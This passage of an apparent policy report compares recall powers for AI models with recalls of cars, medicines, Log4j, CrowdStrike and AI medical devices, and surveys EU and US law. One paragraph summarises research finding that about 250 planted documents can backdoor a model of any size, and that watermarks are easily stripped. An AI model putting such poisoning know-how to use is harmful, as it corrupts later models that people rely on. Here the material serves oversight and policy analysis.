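The provider can tell its customers what the flaw looks like and when the model was writing it. Suppose the owners of half the programs run a scan, the scan finds 80% of the flaws, and the owners repair 75% of those it finds. Then r, the share of flaws repaired, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.3, and 14,000 flawed programs remain. At 100 a month, the corrected model would take nearly 12 years to write that many flawed programs.

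A perfect correction would prevent 1,200 new flawed programs over the following year. Persuading the owners of three quarters of the programs to scan, instead of half, would get 3,000 old ones repaired. The provider may still prefer to spend its money on the model, because it controls the model and customers judge the provider by what the model does next. Noticing the flaw after one month instead of ten would have helped most, because P would have been only 2,000.

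A single search rule can find many copies of a recurring flaw, which helps the people repairing it. Attackers can use the same rule on public code, so the provider may want to warn customers privately before publishing the details. Owners could ask the corrected model to write the repairs, but *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* is a reason for people to review them first. Repairing the code does not recover any data that websites may already have lost through the flaw.

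#### Old output in new training data

Much of what models write ends up on public websites, where developers collect training data for later models. If one model makes a false allegation about a politician, another company's model can learn it. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 deliberately planted documents can teach a model of any size to misbehave in response to particular prompts. Ordinary mistakes probably have a weaker effect because they aren't designed to influence training, but a popular model can repeat a mistake far more than 250 times.

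Developers could leave AI-written text out of their training data if they could recognise it. Some providers add watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text or images as AI-generated, but Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple editing can remove or damage them. The old SQL code in the example would carry no such mark, and much of it would sit in public projects next to code that works well. Even if the provider retrained its model from scratch, the new model could therefore learn the same flaw from programs the old one wrote.

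## Product recalls in other industries and recall powers over AI

Developers have only a few years' experience of correcting released AI models. Carmakers, drug companies and makers of medical devices have recalled products for much longer, and regulators publish figures on how well those recalls work. In the formula for remaining exposure, most of these figures measure a, the share of use that a correction reaches. A few also give an idea of f, how much of the fault the correction prevents. The results depend on whether the maker can find every unit and fix it remotely, who can order the maker to act, and what users have to give up in the meantime.

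### Cars

When a carmaker finds a safety defect in a car sold in the United States, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It then has 60 days to write to the owners and must offer a free repair. If the carmaker does nothing, the government can decide that the car is defective. Registration records make most owners fairly easy to find, but owners have to bring the car in, and many never do.

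NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) examines 3,297 recalls that began between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after a repair became available, the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the vehicles. The yearly figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. These figures exclude vehicles the manufacturer lists as scrapped, stolen or exported, so most of the remaining 39% were presumably still on the road. NHTSA can't verify the manufacturers' numbers.

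Manufacturers fix about 80% of recalled vehicles when the repair is ready within 60 days of the first report to NHTSA, but about 50% when it takes a year. Some of the difference may be because slow repairs tend to belong to large, difficult recalls. But NHTSA also suspects that owners lose interest when they ask for a repair and can't get one. Users of an open-weight model could likewise lose interest if its developer announced a fault months before releasing a corrected version.

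Repair rates also vary with vehicle age. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, manufacturers fixed 84% of vehicles when the oldest was at most three years old, but only 34% when the oldest was four to nine. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows the buyer's address, while older cars have often changed hands. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because the figure rises to 63% for recalls that include vehicles of ten years or more.

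#### Takata

Takata's airbags could explode when they inflated and throw metal at the driver. The recall began in 2014 and covers more than 40 million American vehicles. According to Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*, a trade newsletter article, the airbags have killed 28 people in the United States, and 4.8 million vehicles still have them after twelve years. That is about one in eight of the recalled vehicles. The number was 6 million two years earlier, but scrapping could explain nearly half of the fall, since owners scrap about 4.5% of vehicles a year.

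Replacement parts were scarce at first, and by the fifth quarter of its Takata airbag recalls, Mercedes-Benz had fixed only 12% of the vehicles, compared with 70% in its other recalls. Manufacturers fixed a far larger share where they pushed hardest, so a low completion rate is partly the result of how much effort they chose to make. Owners of some 2006 Ford Rangers received a warning not to drive them, and the share of those trucks with new airbags rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, NHTSA reported at the time. Unlike Ford, the publisher of a model's weights usually doesn't know whom to contact.

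#### Repairs by remote update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Tesla sent the cars new software, so no one had to visit a garage. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 98% had it a year later. At the end of 2025, 23,728 cars still lacked it.

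Reaching the cars was easier than fixing the problem. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). NHTSA listed 20 crashes, and its first tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily turn it off.

If Tesla's update prevented half of the misuse in the cars that received it, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 98% of cars were updated, about 51% of the misuse would remain. A garage repair that worked perfectly but reached only 61% of cars would leave 39%. To match that, Tesla's update would have to prevent about 62% of the misuse in updated cars.

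Waymo's robotaxis are closer to a hosted model because Waymo owns every one. In 2025 some of them stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, and then drove on while children could still have been crossing. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses. A release that reached most of the cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, and the software began to treat a stopped school bus as one the car was blocking.

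According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November. Sending out the software took 12 of the 56 days between the first case and the last update. Waymo formally filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had been updated.

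The update did not stop the cars from passing school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that other such incidents were under investigation. The update may have removed the faulty reasoning completely, but the fault that matters to a child crossing the road is that the car drove past, and that had at least one other cause.

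### Medicines

To withdraw a drug, a company tells wholesalers and pharmacies to stop supplying it. It does not need to find every pill, because patients run out, usually within weeks or months. Most of the delay comes earlier, while doctors, companies and regulators decide whether the drug is causing harm.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals from 1953 to 2013. The median time from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, although a quarter of those drugs took eight years or longer. Doctors have become quicker to report reactions to new drugs, but this has not led to quicker withdrawals.

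A three-year delay is not necessarily negligent, because the first report often describes a single patient who might have fallen ill anyway. The researchers looked only at drugs that were eventually withdrawn. If regulators had acted on every first report, they would also have removed many drugs that turned out to be safe. Even so, regulators withdrew 71% of the drugs on no better evidence than case reports, so they were not always waiting for a large trial.

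#### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller for arthritis. In a large trial published in 2000, patients who took it had more heart attacks than patients who took naproxen, an older painkiller. One explanation was that naproxen protects the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale until its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined 18 randomised trials in the order their results appeared, to find when the danger could have been clear. By the end of 2000 the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the others (95% confidence interval, 1.22 to 4.33). The choice of comparison drug made little difference to this result. Other studies suggested that naproxen lowers the risk of a heart attack by about 14%, which would make a drug with no effect on that risk look about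 16% riskier than naproxen (1 ÷ 0.86), far less than the 130% increase found for rofecoxib.

The analysis concluded that the company should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, and 52 heart attacks are not many. The evidence from the manufacturer's placebo-controlled trials alone was weaker and became statistically convincing only in 2001 or 2002. But even counting from then, most of the delay remains, and someone could have shortened it without a new experiment by repeatedly adding up the existing results.

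Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Some harms from AI could be equally hard to notice. If a chatbot makes its users slightly more likely to quarrel with their families, no single quarrel will look suspicious. The provider of a hosted model has an advantage over Merck because its records of use are in one place, but it still has to look for the pattern.

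#### Who can order a withdrawal

Regulators can end a medicine's approval, but they do so country by country. Onakpoya and colleagues found that only 43 of the 462 withdrawn drugs they studied were removed worldwide, and 179 in just one country. Withdrawals were least common in Africa, where many regulators lack money and staff. A faulty model could likewise stay available through a foreign host after American and European companies stopped offering it.

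Mettler's *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America* lists food, medical devices, some biological products, tobacco and cosmetics among the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order companies to recall. It does not list ordinary medicines, and the FDA has asked in a budget proposal for the power to order recalls of all human and animal drugs. Companies mostly recall drugs voluntarily, partly because they expect lawsuits if they don't.

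Patients lose more from a drug's withdrawal when they have fewer alternatives. Someone who took Vioxx for arthritis could switch to naproxen, but for someone with a rarer illness, the withdrawn drug may have been the only one that worked.

### Software

Log4j is free code that many programs use to keep a record of what they do. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over a program by getting it to record a particular line of text. Typing the line into a search box or login form could be enough. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published a fix almost at once, but it was incomplete, and they published further fixes before the end of the month.

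Log4j's developers had no way of knowing who used it. A programmer might include a ready-made component that had Log4j buried inside another component, and the company that bought the finished program might never have heard of Log4j. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to find and fix their vulnerable systems, and the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that left customers' data exposed. But the government could not find the copies of Log4j for these agencies and companies.

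In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department had told the board that it spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw. The prediction has held up so far. In 2023, two years after the fix, the flaw was among the 15 that attackers most routinely exploited, according to cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allied countries. No regulator has a good figure for how many vulnerable copies were left.

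The Log4j flaw is the closest precedent for a fault in an open-weight model, since anyone can copy the code and the maintainers can't trace the copies. If anything, a model fault would be harder to correct, because companies wanted to repair Log4j and could do so without retraining anything.

#### CrowdStrike

A company that can update all its customers' computers can also break them with a faulty update. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file meant to help its software recognise new attacks. An error in the file made the machines crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already received it.

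Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet downloaded it and those that stayed online long enough to fetch the correction. For many of the rest, someone had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Some customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay on an older version in case a new one had faults, but the setting didn't apply to this kind of file, so they received it too.

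Corrections to AI models carry a similar risk. A new safety classifier could start blocking doctors' questions about drug doses in every hospital that uses the model. The provider could reverse this fairly easily, because its own servers would still be running. A bad update to a model inside a car or a medical device could be much harder to undo. Waymo sent out its school-bus fix in stages over 12 days, which gave it a chance to notice any faults in the new software. CrowdStrike sent its file to everyone at once, and after the crash it promised to release such files in stages.

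The right speed depends on how bad the original fault is. If a fault is killing people every day, 12 days of caution may do more harm than the occasional bad update. CrowdStrike's file was a routine improvement and could easily have waited.

### AI medical devices

Medical devices need a separate comparison because many now contain AI and hospitals already have to deal with their recalls. American companies and the FDA handled 3,934 device recalls from October 2019 to September 2024, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Manufacturers began all of them voluntarily. The FDA has had the power to order a recall since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

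Auditors found that 62% of the 3,934 recalls were still ongoing. Many were recent, but about 880 had started before October 2022. A recall is ongoing until the manufacturer has finished retrieving or repairing the devices, so some of them may already have been fixed. The FDA can't make a manufacturer follow its advice on how to carry out a voluntary recall, and it has too few staff to check on all recalls promptly.

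The first correction doesn't always work. In 2022 the manufacturer of a breathing tube that could block patients' airways warned hospitals and told them what to do if a blockage occurred. Two years later, after dozens of complaints, the manufacturer asked hospitals to stop using the tube and remove it. Patients may also face risks while they wait for a correction. Someone with a recalled machine for sleep apnoea, a condition that interrupts breathing at night, may have to choose between a possibly dangerous device and no treatment.

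#### Recalls soon after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Nearly all had been cleared through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a new trial in patients. Of the 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted a device each time a recall named it. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the events.

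Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for all devices that used the same route. That percentage is a little misleading by itself because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared 18 months ago cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The researchers' survival curve allows for this and is better evidence. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that, so the yearly rate falls from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then 0.9%. Recalls therefore seem to cluster early, when devices are first used on ordinary patients.

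This fits OpenAI's argument that real use reveals faults that tests miss. It is also an argument for better tests, since hospitals were already treating patients with the devices when the faults were found. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recall events were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

#### Missing clinical validation

The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported a clinical test, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. Devices with no reported test had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. For example, if 4% of devices with a reported test were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

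An association of this size is a good reason to look harder at untested devices, but it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls. A careful company may both run trials and write better software, in which case forcing a careless one to run a trial might help less than the figure suggests. Devices without a reported trial might also be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice faults. And the public summary might not mention testing that a company did.

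Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their devices had nearly six times the odds of being recalled. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that they sell more units of each device, so faults come to light sooner. The study doesn't adjust for how many hospitals use each device.

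It also leaves out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. A company that quietly corrects its AI over the internet would look safer than one that reports the same correction. Waymo's recall entered the public record only because the company decided, after updating every car, that the update was a recall.

Despite these doubts, requiring a trial before clearance seems reasonable for devices that could seriously hurt someone. The researchers also suggest a clearance that expires unless the company supplies evidence from use. Hospitals could then get a promising device sooner, and the manufacturer would have to keep checking it. A similar licence could work for a hosted model, because the provider can switch the model off when the licence runs out. It would have little effect on published weights, because the provider can't switch off copies that others have downloaded.

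### Powers in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, separately from general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

The provider of a high-risk system has to act first. Article 20 requires it to correct or remove a system that breaks the rules and to tell the distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or basic rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Under Article 79, a national authority that has evaluated a system can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must then act on every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can ban the system from the national market or have it withdrawn or recalled.

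For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider before a request is made, and that the Commission can make the provider's promises legally binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

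The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

Article 20 was originally also due to apply from August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in a package of amendments set out in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 20 does not yet bind providers in December 2026. Article 79, which is in a different chapter, began to apply in August. For now its main use is probably against practices that the Act bans, such as AI that manipulates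 people into harming themselves.

#### Whether these powers reach copies

An Article 93 request goes to the model's provider. A provider that has published the weights can't delete the copies other people hold, however large the fine.

A company that trains someone else's model further can become a provider itself, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most derivatives use far less. A hobbyist's compressed copy may therefore have no provider whom the Commission could ask to correct it.

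Article 79 may be more useful here, even though it covers systems and not models. Suppose a German firm downloads a faulty model and builds it into software for hospitals. The authority can order the firm to correct or recall its software without involving the model's developer, who might be in China or have gone out of business. Authorities can therefore use ordinary product rules to deal with a downloaded copy when a company sells something built on it, but not when someone runs the model privately to write fraudulent emails.

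### Powers in the United States

The order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was the first known American use of export controls on a particular AI model for national security reasons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Under export law, letting a foreign employee in California use controlled technology can count as an export, even though nothing crosses a border.

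The law can also bind the developer's customers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool or automated agent that might send requests to the suspended models, and to check whether a supplier was doing so for them. If a contractor held a private copy of a controlled model on its own servers, the government could in principle forbid the contractor to share it with foreigners. In this respect, export controls go further than a request under Article 93.

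Export controls largely stop applying once a model is published, because American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can freely obtain. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it left out open-weight ones, and the government dropped it that May. Officials could try to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, but an export ban would be too late once people in other countries have the file.

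The law appeals to governments mainly because it is fast, but its speed is also the main objection to it. The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 without publishing its evidence or holding a hearing. Before the FDA can order a device recall, it must tell the manufacturer to stop selling the device and warn users, and then offer a hearing. The same sequence seems sensible for AI, because it stops the immediate danger quickly and makes the government defend its decision soon afterwards.

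#### California's shutdown bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly and fully. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

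Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. In 2025, California passed a different law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off switch.

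SB 1047's shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives under the developer's control. Earlier drafts were broader, and developers of open-weight models had objected that they could never comply. The final wording was fairer to them, but it let a developer satisfy the duty for a published model by switching off its own copy while thousands of others kept running.

Another part of the bill came closer to reaching those copies. It would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's machines, but only if the customer rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models. Running a downloaded model takes far less, so most users would have been below the threshold. Lowering it would cover more of them, but cloud companies would then have to police many ordinary customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would likewise put the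 duty on developers.

### How AI compares

| Product | Can the maker find every unit? | Can it act at a distance? | Who can order action? | How much, how fast? | What do users lose meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repaired in a garage | Most owners | No | NHTSA | 61% in about 15 months | Usually little, but the whole car if it is unsafe to drive |
| Car updated remotely | Yes | Yes, if the car is online | NHTSA | Tesla 98% in about 15 months, Waymo 100% in 12 days | Little |
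| Medicine | Pharmacies, but not every patient | No, but supplies run out | National regulators, by ending approval | First withdrawal typically 3 years after the first report, for drugs launched since 1960 | The treatment, if there is no alternative |
| Shared code (Log4j) | No | No | Governments, mostly for their own agencies | Attackers still used the flaw two years later | Little, apart from the work of updating |
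| Centrally updated software (CrowdStrike) | Yes | Yes, unless the computer can't start | Regulators in some industries | Bad file withdrawn in 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand | Every affected computer |
| Medical device | Most hospitals, fewer home users | Sometimes, for software | FDA, which last did so in 1992 | 38% of recalls from 2020 to 2024 finished | Possibly vital treatment |
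| Hosted AI model | Yes, except on some partners' systems | Yes | European Commission, US government through export controls | Nearly all use, within hours or days | Every application that has no fallback |
| Open-weight AI model | No | No | The same authorities, but only over companies they can identify | Unknown, and probably low for private copies | Nothing, if they ignore the recall |

The percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things. The car figures are shares of vehicles, while the device figure is the share of recalls that have finished. A recall of 10,000 pacemakers can count as ongoing if one is still missing.

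A hosted model is easier to disable than a car because nobody has to bring it in. Waymo's recall is the best precedent because it combines central control with a physical danger that everyone recognises. However, switching off a hosted model can affect all of its users at once. Carmakers rarely face this problem because garages repair recalled cars one at a time while the rest keep running.

Published model weights are harder to retrieve than a medicine. Once pharmacies had no more Vioxx to sell, patients used up or threw away the tablets they had left, so nobody had to collect them. Weights don't get used up, and one surviving copy can supply any number of new users.

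A car recall becomes less urgent with time even if no more cars are repaired, because old cars are scrapped. At the scrapping rate of 4.5% a year, half of the remaining Takata vehicles would be gone in about 15 years. Old AI models also fall out of use as people switch to better ones, probably much faster than old cars do. But someone who wants a particular dangerous ability has less reason to switch if newer models refuse to help.

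The comparison is also weak because the motives differ. Drivers who don't respond to a recall letter are usually busy, doubtful or unaware of it, and the Ford Ranger campaign showed that persistence can persuade many of them. It would not persuade someone who wants a model without safeguards.

Recall powers in other industries work largely as threats. The FDA has not ordered a device recall for more than 30 years, yet companies began nearly 4,000 device recalls in five years. They know that the agency could act, that patients could sue and that hospitals might stop buying from them. A large AI provider faces similar pressures, but someone who reposts a faulty model under a false name faces almost none. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily suggests that these pressures aren't always enough even for a large provider.

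The car industry's progress reports on recalls would be easy to copy for AI. After a recall, a carmaker reports the number of vehicles it has fixed, quarterly for two years and then annually for three more. AI law has no close equivalent. The provider of a hosted model could report how much of its traffic still reached the faulty version, including traffic through partner platforms. Hugging Face could count how many declared derivatives had moved to corrected weights. The totals would still omit private copies, but the public would have measured figures for some of what it now guesses.
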